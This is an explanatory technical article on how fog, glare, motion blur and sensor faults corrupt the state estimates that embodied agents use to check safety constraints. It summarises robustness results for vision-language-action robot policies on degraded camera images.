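# Safety constraints for embodied agents when their perception is degraded

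## What a safety constraint is and why it depends on perception

An embodied agent is a system that senses the physical world and acts in it, such as a robot arm, a drone or a self-driving car. Its designers give it safety constraints, which are conditions on the true state of the world that the agent must maintain, such as a minimum distance from people. The agent cannot observe the true state directly, so it checks each constraint against a state estimate, a description of the world that it computes from its sensor data. Fog, glare, motion blur or a faulty sensor can make the estimate wrong.

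Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall, but its camera overestimates the distance by 0.6 m. When the robot is 0.3 m away, the estimate is 0.9 m, so it keeps driving. When it touches the wall, the estimate is 0.6 m, twice the required distance, and the safety check still passes. The rule is sensible and the software that enforces it works as designed, but the distance estimate it uses is wrong.

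An error of 0.6 m is far larger than a depth camera's normal error. *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025) found an average error below 2 cm for all four cameras at distances up to 1.75 m. Depth estimates can be less accurate in bad weather. In a rainy street scene in *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation via Learning with Motion and Structure Priors* (2025), two earlier depth-estimation models overestimated the distance in a blurred region that partly hid a car.

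### How a vision-language-action model produces an action

An agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to its actions. In a traditional robot, engineers assemble the policy by hand as a pipeline of separate modules that recognise objects, plan, and drive the motors. Many newer systems instead use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs actions. In *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, Sapkota, Cao and colleagues (2025) trace the concept to 2021–2022 and cover more than 80 such models from a three-year period. Developers usually test VLAs on robot arms, but they also build them for driving.

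*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA as having three parts. A visual encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents what it shows. A language backbone, which is a large language model like those behind chatbots, combines these lists with the words of the instruction. An action decoder converts the result into motor commands. Some decoders divide each movement into numbered bins and choose among them the way a language model chooses its next word. Others output continuous values, such as the velocity of a gripper, either in one pass or by gradually reshaping random noise into a movement. Many models also output a short run of future actions from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother but also means that one bad image can affect several actions.

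Most VLAs learn by imitating people's demonstrations of a task. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the demonstrator's action, given the images and the instruction. This objective doesn't include an explicit distance or constraint. A VLA may keep clear of a wall because its demonstrators did, without computing the distance in a form that an engineer could read and check. To get an explicit constraint, engineers have to add either a penalty during training or a separate safety filter, which is a component that changes or blocks any action that would break the constraint. The robot still relies on its sensors in both cases.

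### Three forms of constraint

Control engineers usually write a safety constraint as a set of safe states. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) defines this set as the states x where a function h(x) ≥ 0, and defines a system as safe if it never leaves the set after starting inside it. For the wall, h(x) = d − 0.3, where d is the robot's true distance from it in metres. Control barrier functions turn such an h into a limit on the robot's actions.

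The function isn't always a simple distance. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) uses h = |α| − arcsin(r/d) to keep a robot from ever pointing at an obstacle, where α is the angle between the robot's heading and the obstacle, r is the obstacle's radius and d is the distance to it. If the radius is 0.5 m, the true distance is 1 m and the heading is 20° off the obstacle's centre, the obstacle extends 30° to each side, so h is −10° and the robot is on course to hit it. With the 0.6 m error from the wall example, the distance appears to be 1.6 m and the obstacle appears to extend only about 18° to each side, so h is roughly +2° and the check passes.

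Another form is a budget on accumulated safety cost. The designer assigns a cost to each unsafe event, say 1 per collision, and requires that the expected total over a task stay below a limit b:

E[Σ c(xₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

Here c is the cost of taking action aₜ in state xₜ. This form suits learned policies because training can reduce a total cost in much the same way as it increases a reward. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists "policy safety costs" in its entry on SafeVLA (a method for training VLAs to act safely) and related work. Unlike a safe set, a budget allows occasional violations. Its dependence on perception is also easy to miss, because a simulator has the exact position of every object and can count costs exactly during training. On a real robot, a collision adds to the total only if a sensor or a person registers it, and the trained policy still chooses its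 actions from images.

The third form is a plain rule about distance or speed. Factories use one called speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops as a person comes near. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, now includes it, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. It was previously in a separate specification for robots that work alongside people. The wall rule is also a distance rule, and it shows that such a rule is a very simple safe set. Rules that tie speed to distance carry an additional risk, because a robot that overestimates the distance can approach too fast as well as come too close.

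In all of these forms, the constraint applies to the true state, but the agent can check only its estimate of that state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes three steps from state to action. The true state x produces an observation, such as an image, an estimator turns the observation into a state estimate x̂, and the controller computes the action from x̂. Safety requires h(x) ≥ 0, but the agent can only test whether h(x̂) ≥ 0. Dean and colleagues write the relation as x̂ = x + e(x), where the exact error e is unknown. Passing the check therefore supports a conclusion about the true state only if e can be bounded and the margin is large enough to absorb it. At the moment of contact with the wall, the apparent margin is 0.3 m and the error is 0.6 m.

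*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports something close to the wall case on a real four-legged robot. A motion-capture system gave the robot the obstacles' positions at the start, and from then on it relied on odometry, its own running estimate of how far it had moved. The odometry underestimated the true distance by up to 18%, and the experimenters added a sideways error of 15 cm. With a standard safety filter, which treats the estimate as exact, the robot entered an obstacle's keep-out zone in 3 of 10 runs. This shows that a correct filter can fail on hardware solely because its input is wrong. The sideways error led the robot into the first obstacle, on one side of the course. The same error would have steered it clear of the second obstacle, on the other side, but the robot was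 so much further along than its odometry showed that it hit that obstacle anyway. The experiment involved no camera or fog, and part of the error was artificial, so the 3 in 10 rate doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in service.

### Seeing less, seeing wrongly, and not registering the error

Perception can fail by missing what is there. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) tested an object detector for drones in simulated fog. The detector's confidence on ordinary camera images fell to zero at medium and far range in every scene but one, and in a city scene it was only 0.28 even at the closest range. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes missed detections, in which a single object is lost, from blind regions, in which a whole area is lost.

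Missing information does limited harm as long as the system treats it as missing, but it becomes dangerous when the system takes "nothing detected" to mean "nothing there". *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case with a stopped car ahead. The vehicle's tracker remembers earlier detections, which fills the gap when the detector first misses the car. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker drops the car, and the vehicle's state estimate shows the lane as empty. Five more misses then lead to a crash.

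At that point the agent sees wrongly, meaning that it has a definite value that is false. The wall example is one such case. *MonoMPC* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) reports another, in which a robot that navigated by a single camera had collisions. A standard navigation system built its obstacle map from estimated depth, and errors in the estimates made the map show free space where there was none. This happened without any bad weather. An error in the opposite direction is usually less harmful, since a robot that underestimates the distance to a wall stops early, but a car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there can cause a collision behind it.

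The most dangerous of the three failures is a wrong estimate that nothing in the system flags. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways an agent can respond when it detects that its perception is poor, including looking again, changing viewpoint, checking by touch, moving less and deferring. High uncertainty triggers these responses, so none of them starts if the estimate is wrong but the uncertainty stays low. The constraint check makes matters worse because it passes, which clears the robot to continue towards the wall at its usual speed. The robot's log then contains no violation, and anyone who assesses its safety from that log will count the run as a good one.

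Even comparing several predictions does not always reveal a perception failure. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tracked the average and spread of predictions for a stop sign that a person partly hid from an approaching car. A wide spread could serve as a warning, but some of the failures in its road tests were cases of what the paper calls "consensus on non-detection", in which the predictions agreed that there was no sign.

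The ranking has exceptions. A car that correctly detects sudden fog at motorway speed may not have enough road left to stop, while an unflagged error that makes obstacles look nearer than they are may only cause delay. But an unflagged error never triggers the later safeguards that depend on an alarm.

Much of the research on raising that alarm relies on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge. More data could reduce it, unlike the uncertainty caused by random sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those on which the model was trained or calibrated. Yun and Azizan show that a standard safety filter can fail when such inputs go unnoticed. They trained a simulated four-legged robot's perception on high-contrast scenes with a ball as the obstacle, then tested it in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. Even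 with the filter running, collisions rose from 2% of trials to 97%. The test also replaced the ball with a cube, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the fog.

An uncertainty score is itself an estimate, so a network can be badly wrong and still have a low score. Fog also complicates the textbook division between uncertainty from limited training and uncertainty from missing information, because it causes both in a model trained in clear weather. More training can make fog familiar to the model, but it cannot recover the information lost when fog keeps light from reaching the lens.

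### What counts as degraded perception

Degraded perception is a loss of information or accuracy caused by weather, light, motion or a faulty sensor. It can occur even when the image is clear. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) simulates ten conditions, including low light, water drops on the lens and delayed observations, where each image can be sharp but out of date.

An attack can also produce the same wrong estimate. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety and security in embodied AI, covers sensor spoofing, in which someone feeds false signals to a laser scanner or a satellite-positioning receiver. An attacker can search for the input that does the most damage to a particular model. Fog is not tailored to a model in this way, and engineers can estimate from weather records how often it will occur, but it can affect every camera on a vehicle at once and last for hours. Some defences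 suggested in the survey work against both, such as comparing perception with a map, checking consistency from one frame to the next, and entering a safe mode when confidence is low.

An unfamiliar scene in clear view is a separate problem. In another simulation, Yun and Azizan trained a small race car's perception on laser scans of round obstacles, then put much larger squares, triangles and stars in its way. With a standard filter, the share of runs with a collision rose from zero to 18%, although nothing had degraded the scanner. Training on more shapes would be a natural remedy for this, whereas an agent whose sensor has lost the information needs a clean lens, another kind of sensor or a lower speed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness benchmark for VLAs, accordingly tests blur and fog as a separate dimension called "sensor noise".

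The line between degraded and normal perception is not always sharp. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robot guided by a camera collided with a sheet of glass because the glass did not appear in the depth image. The camera was working and its view was clear, but this type of sensor detects transparent objects poorly. Proximity sensors on the robot's arm did detect the glass.

For vehicles, engineers deal with part of the problem by restricting where and when a system may operate. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function" (industry standard SAE J3016, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). Under safety guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must also detect when those conditions no longer hold, and then hand control to a human driver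 or reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state for when it cannot continue its trip. The wall problem recurs here, because "Do not drive in dense fog" is itself a constraint on the true state of the world, and a car that judges fog by its cameras is checking that constraint with the sensors that fog impairs.

### From the signal to the action

Weather, light, motion or a fault first changes what the sensors deliver. The policy controlling the robot arm or car then turns the altered signal into movement. Meanwhile, a runtime monitor, which checks inputs, internal signals or outputs during operation, may detect the failing sensor or the policy's uncertainty. The system can use that information to lower the speed, increase the required distance or widen the constraint to cover the likely error. At this step, it matters whether engineers wrote the constraint down or a network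 learned it from the same cameras. When the agent can no longer see well enough to keep its constraints, it has to fall back on slowing down, stopping or asking for help.

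## How fog, glare, blur and sensor faults change what an agent receives

Fog, glare, motion and hardware faults each damage a sensor's signal through a different physical process, which affects how fast the error grows with distance or speed and whether the data contain any sign of it.

### Fog in a camera image

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight into the lens along the same path. The object looks fainter and whiter. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, gives the brightness of a pixel as

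I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres, and β is a coefficient that rises with the density of the fog. The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Against a background of pure fog, the object's contrast is (I − A)/A, which works out as (J − A)/A multiplied by t. Writing C₀ for the contrast in clear air gives

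C = C₀·exp(−βd)

Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to a fixed threshold. The International Commission on Illumination set that threshold at 5%, according to *Expressway visibility estimation based on image entropy and piecewise stationary time series* (2018), so visibility is −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β, where β is the extinction coefficient. Fog officially means visibility below 1 km, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) converts to a β of at least 0.003 per metre. If visibility is 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, so an object 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 50 m away keeps about 22%.

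Some researchers use a stricter threshold. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) uses 2%, which makes visibility 3.912/β and raises the figure for the same fog from 100 m to 130 m. A rule such as "do not drive below 100 m visibility" is therefore ambiguous without a stated threshold.

The model also assumes that the fog is equally bright everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) describes this assumption as generally valid only by day. At night, a car's headlamps light up the fog directly ahead. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) measured targets under headlamps in a fog chamber and needed a separate coefficient for the light scattered by the fog. The standard camera lost a lot of contrast as the fog thickened.

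Fog can lower contrast without removing the information a detector needs. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) simulated the same street scenes with and without fog and scored vehicle detectors on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed and false detections. A detector trained on clear images scored 0.69 in clear air and 0.27 at 50 m visibility. Removing the fog from the images with software raised the score to 0.44 at best, while training the detector on foggy images raised it to 0.65. Most of the loss therefore came from training the detector on clear images. The rest probably reflects missing information, since the test included vehicles up to 100 m away. On a real camera, electronic noise could hide some of the faint contrast that the fog-trained detector used.

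The same experiment is a reason not to trust an image just because it looks clear. At 50 m visibility, detection was worse with the defogging network that restored the images most faithfully than with a 2009 method whose output looked much less like the originals.

### Lidar and radar in fog

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo from an object at range R is multiplied by exp(−2αR), where α corresponds to β. At 50 m in the 100 m fog above, about 5% of the clear-air echo returns.

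Fog droplets also produce echoes. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the echo from the droplets is stronger than the echo from an object, the lidar records a false point in mid-air and misses the object behind it. In one of the paper's calculations, thick fog hides an object 30 m away. The false points cluster in directions where there is nothing solid at moderate range. In a real foggy scene, they filled the open space on one side of the road, but almost none appeared on the other side, where there was a hill.

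A distance constraint can then trigger needlessly or fail to trigger when it should. The car may brake for the false points, but if software discards them as noise, the road may look empty when it isn't. Recording the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest reduces the false points but doesn't eliminate them. In Panwar and colleagues' simulation, lidar returned essentially nothing from beyond 36 m when visibility was 50 m.

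Radar passes through fog because its waves are much longer than the droplets are wide. Panwar and colleagues give about 4 mm for automotive radar against 1–40 micrometres for the droplets, whereas lidar's wavelength is around one micrometre. But the longer wavelength also reduces detail. An antenna can separate directions that differ by roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so a 10 cm antenna resolves about 2°, or 2 m at a distance of 50 m, which is coarse enough to merge a pedestrian with a parked car. *DinoRADE* (2026) describes this difficulty with pedestrians and cyclists, and *RADE-Net* (2026) detected both poorly, partly because they reflect radar weakly and partly because its data contained few of them. Radar also produces false and missing returns when its signal bounces off several surfaces, and *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes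 that rain and snow can still affect it.

Results differ on how much radar helps. In the simulations in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a system with lidar and a camera fell to an average precision of 33 out of 100 in fog, while the best combination of radar and camera reached 65 in some foggy scenes. Panwar and colleagues added radar to lidar and cameras and gained only about 0.01 on their 0-to-1 scale, with the smallest gain in the thickest fog. Their radar faced forwards and covered fewer than half of the vehicles in range, which may explain the difference. They also assumed that fog has no effect on radar, so their result cannot show whether it does.

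### Glare

Each pixel in a camera collects light until it is full, or saturated, and any further light leaves its value unchanged. If a low sun and a white lorry in front of it both saturate their pixels, those pixels all record the same maximum value, and no later processing can distinguish the lorry from the sun.

Bright light also reflects between the lens elements and scatters off dust and scratches, which spreads a veil of stray light over parts of the image that are not saturated. If the stray light is as bright as the scene, it halves the contrast. Fog has a similar effect. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, found that ranking the models by how much lens flare hurts them gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much haze does, with a rank correlation of 0.944. It still tests the two separately, because similar rankings can have different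 causes. Shading the lens or turning the camera can remove glare but does nothing about fog. Unlike fog, glare also doesn't get worse with the distance of the object.

Exposure control can solve only part of the problem. A shorter exposure preserves detail in bright areas but loses it to sensor noise in dark ones, so a camera that captures a sunlit road clearly may miss a person standing in the shade. Automatic exposure also takes time to adjust, so a car leaving a tunnel may first record several nearly white frames. Some cameras combine a long and a short exposure to cover a wider range of brightness, but a moving object can appear twice if the two exposures happen at different moments.

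### Motion blur

A camera records everything that reaches a pixel while the shutter is open, so an object that moves during that time leaves a smear. For sideways motion, the length of the smear is roughly

blur in pixels ≈ focal length × speed × exposure time ÷ distance

The focal length here is in pixels and is calculated from the image width and the angle of view. A camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 100° view, such as the one in *FogDrive*, has a focal length of 537 pixels. A narrower view at the same image width gives a longer focal length.

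Suppose a robot arm's camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves at 1 m/s past a cup 0.5 m away, with an exposure of 20 ms. The camera travels 2 cm while the shutter is open, and the cup smears over 40 pixels. Details smaller than about 2 cm along the direction of motion, such as the gap between a gripper finger and the handle, blend into their surroundings. If a car with the *FogDrive* camera passes a parked vehicle 10 m to its side at 15 m/s, with a 10 ms exposure, the smear is only 8 pixels. The car moves much faster than the arm, but its smear is smaller largely because the parked vehicle is much farther from the camera than the cup is.

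Blur from camera rotation does not depend on an object's distance. If the arm's camera turns at 57° (one radian) per second, everything in view smears by about 20 pixels.

Cutting the exposure from 20 ms to 2 ms would reduce the cup's smear to 4 pixels but would let in only a tenth of the light. Blur is therefore worst in dim surroundings, where the camera needs long exposures. Unlike fog, blur also depends on the agent's speed, and halving the speed halves the smear.

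### Sensor faults

Some hardware faults are obvious from the data stream, while others leave sharp and plausible images.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Is it obvious? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost camera | No frames, or a black image | Usually, unless software fills the gap with an old frame |
| Dead pixels | A few points that never change | Yes, after comparing different scenes |
| Dirt or a water drop | A dark or blurred patch at a fixed place | Often not, if the patch resembles background |
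| Frozen frame | The same sharp image again and again | Not from any single image |
| Delayed frame | A sharp, moving but outdated view | No, unless the timestamps are reliable |
| Miscalibration | A clear image that places objects wrongly | No, the image itself has no defect |

The silent faults can cause large errors. If a car approaches an obstacle at 15 m/s and its images arrive 0.2 s late, the obstacle is 3 m nearer than it appears. If a knock turns the camera by 1°, an object 50 m away appears almost 0.9 m to the side of its true position, so the state estimate can place a stopped car outside the lane. Many datasets can't reveal a delay. In *FogDrive*, for instance, all sensors record at the same simulated moment.

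The software that processes the images also affects whether a failure is visible. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) compared three programs that estimate a camera's path from video, using a recorded drive with artificial noise, blur and weather added. ORB-SLAM2, which tracks distinctive points chosen by hand-written rules, returned no usable path in 39 of 101 runs. The two programs based on neural networks, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, returned a path every time, but under the rain, fog and lighting effects it was often more than 100 m off. Corruption doesn't account for all of that error, because their median errors over eleven clean drives were already 65 m and 82 m. Even so, a wrong path goes straight to the planner without triggering the fallback that a missing path can.

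### How benchmarks imitate degradation

Waiting for the right weather is slow, so researchers usually add degradation to clear recordings. The most common protocol comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption to ordinary photographs, including noise, motion blur, frost, fog and changes in brightness, but not glare. Each type had five levels, which became the corruption severity scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). To score a model on one corruption, they added up its error rates over the five levels and divided the sum by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network.

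The severity levels are image filter settings and don't correspond to physical quantities, so "fog at severity 3" can't be converted to metres of visibility. The protocol's fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the photograph without regard to distance. It can therefore hide a near object as thoroughly as a far one, which can't happen in uniform fog under the contrast law.

Some studies also avoid the ends of the scale. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used only level 3 in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. *SwordBench* (2026) dropped level 5 because it often hides the object completely, and a wrong answer then reveals little about the model. A higher level does not always make the task harder. In the simulated rain used by Thomas and colleagues, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112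 m at level 1 to 88 m at level 5.

Other simulations are based on physics. Hahner and colleagues took lidar scans recorded in clear weather and calculated, for each point, how much fog would weaken the echo and whether a false echo from the droplets would replace it. An attenuation coefficient (α) of 0.06 per metre corresponds to a visibility of about 50 m.

They then tested detectors on real fog. One of them, PV-RCNN, had an average precision for cars of 77 out of 100 in clear weather and 46 in dense fog, though the clear and foggy test scenes were different, so fog may not explain the whole gap. Training it on simulated fog raised the dense-fog score only to 47.4, a tiny gain compared with the near-complete recovery that Panwar and colleagues reported for camera images, where the training and test fog were both simulated. Part of the difference may come from lidar losing more information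 than a camera, and part from real fog differing from the simulated fog, which has the same density everywhere.

### What synthetic corruption leaves out

Agnihotri and colleagues checked whether models that label every pixel of a street scene cope well with real weather if they cope well with synthetic corruption. When performance was averaged over all corruptions, the correlation between synthetic and real results was 0.76. For snow it was 0.87, but for fog it was only 0.35, and for synthetic brightness against real night scenes it was 0.27. Synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. An average score over many corruptions may therefore be a fair guide to general robustness, but a good score on synthetic fog is weak evidence that a system can handle real fog.

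The choice of simulation can change which system is more accurate. Thomas and colleagues found DPVO more accurate than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons using simple image filters, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons using effects that took account of the scene's structure. DROID-SLAM was also more accurate on real drives in rain and winter. On a real evening drive, DPVO was more accurate by 11 m, although DROID-SLAM had been more accurate by 5.5 m in the synthetic lighting test. The results from real drives are tentative because there was only one drive per condition, each on a different route. Thomas and colleagues point out that changing the brightness of a whole image leaves out headlights, automatic exposure, camera noise and blur that depends on motion.

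Making synthetic weather look like real weather is a partial remedy. *CrowdCC* adjusts its rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real photographs, but it doesn't establish that models rank in the same order on synthetic and real images.

A filter applied to recorded images also stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas a real robot gets sharper images when it slows down, and a car may escape the sun's glare when it turns a corner. Filters that treat each image separately miss faults that persist from one image to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew a new fog pattern for every photograph, but a smear of mud hides the same part of the view until someone cleans the lens.

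### A sensitivity study of stop-sign detection

A driving simulator can vary the weather while a car moves through it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used one to test five object detectors on a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. The detectors passed if their average confidence that the sign was there reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from it, the distance the car needed to stop on a dry road.

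The first 972 scenarios covered every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Fog density and sun height had the largest effects. Thicker fog lowered the YOLOv8 detector's confidence at every degree of obstruction, including none, which is the study's clearest evidence that fog alone does harm.

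Confidence could also fall as the car got closer. On a rainy night with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 m and dropped to 0.55 three metres later. A car that had begun to brake might release the brakes at that point.

The study's cases of glare and of severe fog in low light are harder to interpret because both also changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour.

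| Conditions, all with an altered sign | Average confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|
| Clear air, high sun | about 0.40 |
| Clear air, "severe sun glare" | about 0.40 |
| Fog density 71%, low sun | about 0.02 |

At the stopping distance, the glare case is no worse than the altered sign alone. It also offers little evidence about glare, because the sun is 10° below the horizon, which the study elsewhere treats as night. The large drop to 0.02 reflects fog and low sun together, on a sign that the detectors already struggled to recognise. In that case, confidence reached 0.75 only when the car was 11–12 m away.

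The simulator's weather is simplified and its cameras produce no motion blur. Fog density is a percentage rather than a visibility in metres, so it can't be compared directly with the contrast law. The real-road tests used a person standing in front of the sign, so they don't confirm the results for fog or low light. The study also used the dry-road stopping distance in its rain scenarios, although its own formula gives about 51 m on wet asphalt. Some of the rain scenarios that passed may therefore have been unsafe.

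## How robot manipulation policies perform with degraded cameras

Policies for robot arms can complete more than 90% of their tasks with clear camera images and still fail at most of them when the images degrade. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects. Its Spatial, Object and Goal suites contain short tasks, and its Long suite contains tasks with several steps. Each policy ran 500 episodes per suite in each condition, first with clean images and then with 18 or 19 types of corruption at severities 3 to 5.

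Success rates on the Long suite, in per cent and averaged over the corruption types, were:

| Policy | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 55.5 | 20.5 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.4 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| π0.5 | 92.0 | 76.1 | 65.6 | 47.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 94.4 | 63.5 | 41.0 | 26.2 |
| StableVLA | 93.6 | 76.3 | 62.4 | 45.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT (a retrained version of OpenVLA) and π0.5 are large models that were trained on data from many other robots before LIBERO. VLA-Adapter is much smaller and had no such earlier training, and StableVLA is a modified version of it. VLA-Adapter and OpenVLA-OFT tie on clean images, but OpenVLA-OFT is 14 points ahead at severity 5. Performance fell less on the short tasks in the other three suites, where π0.5 still succeeded in 62% to 76% of episodes at severity 5.

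### Blur often does more harm than fog

An average of 47.7% suggests a policy that works about half the time, but π0.5 almost always failed under some corruptions and was barely affected by others. These are success rates on the Long suite at severity 5:

| Corruption | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | OpenVLA-OFT | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Defocus blur | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
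| Motion blur | 1.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Zoom blur | 1.0 | 2.0 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.0 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 25.0 |
| Fog | 50.2 | 12.6 | 37.8 | 57.0 |
| Spatter on the lens | 90.0 | 36.2 | 71.8 | 87.2 |
| Brightness | 93.2 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

OpenVLA was even more sensitive to blur. At severity 3 on the Spatial suite, it failed every episode under motion blur but succeeded in 75% under fog, close to its 80% success rate with clean images.

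Blur likely disrupts manipulation more than fog because it smears the edges an arm needs to line up its gripper, while fog lowers contrast but leaves edges in place. But severity levels aren't physical units, so fog and blur at severity 5 may not be equally strong.

Other experiments confirm the weakness in π0.5 but not in every policy. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs at three levels of motion blur. π0.5 kept 67% of its clean success rate at the mild level, 36% at the medium level and 0.5% at the strong level, while a policy called TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three. They didn't test fog. Blocking part of the view reduced success the most on average, to about a third of the seven policies' clean rate.

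In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), fog harmed one small policy, SmolVLA, more than motion blur did. At severity 5, its success rate on the long tasks fell from 71.5% to 63.0% under motion blur and to 46.0% under fog. The larger GR00T N1.7 lost only a few points under either. The corruption began partway through each task, after the policy had seen some clean images, so these losses aren't directly comparable with those in Fu and colleagues' tests.

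*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a policy that uses a history of video frames. The policy succeeded in 87.8% of episodes under motion blur but did worse in fog. The paper attributes this to the fog filter, which draws a new random pattern for every frame and so makes the history inconsistent. Real fog doesn't flicker like that, so some of this weakness may come from the simulation.

The name of a corruption can also be misleading. The "motion blur" in *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a mild, uniform softening over a square of 5 by 5 pixels. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 93.7% of episodes under it, but that is only weak evidence of how it would handle the long smears that a fast-moving arm produces.

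### The layer between the camera and the language model

In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a small network called the projector converts the visual encoder's output into a form that the language model can use. Fu and colleagues compared the signals at each stage for clean and corrupted images and traced much of the damage to the projector. The usual projector is a simple network with no mechanism for separating noise from useful information.

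They replaced it with an adapter based on the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing a signal while keeping what matters for a task:

minimise I(X; Z) − β·I(Z; S)

X is the encoder's output, Z is the projector's output and S is the clean information that the task requires. I(X; Z) is the amount of information that X and Z share, and β sets how strongly the compression must preserve S. The adapter doesn't calculate these quantities while the robot runs. Fu and colleagues instead derived a filter from the formula, under simplifying assumptions about the data. It works in five steps:

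1. Each number in the encoder's list for an image patch belongs to one feature, or channel. The adapter divides the channels into groups.
2. Within each group, it compares every channel with a learned mixture of the channels, multiplying their values patch by patch and adding up the products: G = QᵀK. The sum is large when both respond at the same patches, for example those that show a cup.
3. It converts each sum into a gate between 0 and 1: A = sigmoid(τG), where τ is a learned scale.
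4. It passes the channels through a small network to get V, then combines them in proportion to the gates: Z = VA. Channels that respond to the same object should reinforce each other, while isolated noise should contribute little.
5. It adds the result to the output of an ordinary projector, multiplied by tanh(λ). With the published λ of 0.3, this factor is about 0.29.

The ordinary projector in step 5 preserves fine spatial detail that the filter can remove. Without the projector, the average success rate on corrupted LIBERO images fell from 79.1% to 76.0%.

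Fu and colleagues expect a channel of pure noise to get a gate near zero because its sums are near zero, but the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. Their derivation includes a threshold that would lower the gate, but their formula for the adapter omits it. The adapter may therefore work partly for reasons other than the one they give.

In simulation, StableVLA succeeded in 79.1% of episodes and VLA-Adapter in 58.5%, averaged over the four suites and three severities. Fu and colleagues report this gain of 20.6 percentage points as a relative improvement of 35.2%. Part of the gain may come from training, because they used VLA-Adapter's published version on LIBERO but trained StableVLA themselves and chose one of its settings separately for each suite. StableVLA still did poorly on long tasks under the most severe blur, where success stayed between 1% and 11%.

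π0.5 averaged 76.2% on the same measure, but one of its results looks like an error. Its success under altered brightness in the Goal suite is 8.2% at severity 3 and about 97% at both harsher levels. If the correct figure is 98.2%, the average rises to 76.7%.

### Results on a real robot

Fu and colleagues also tested three of the policies on a two-armed robot with a camera on its head and one on each wrist. They added noise and defocus blur to the images digitally, and in separate trials put oil or a plastic cover on the lens. Each policy had ten trials per task in each condition, so one trial changes a success rate by 10 percentage points.

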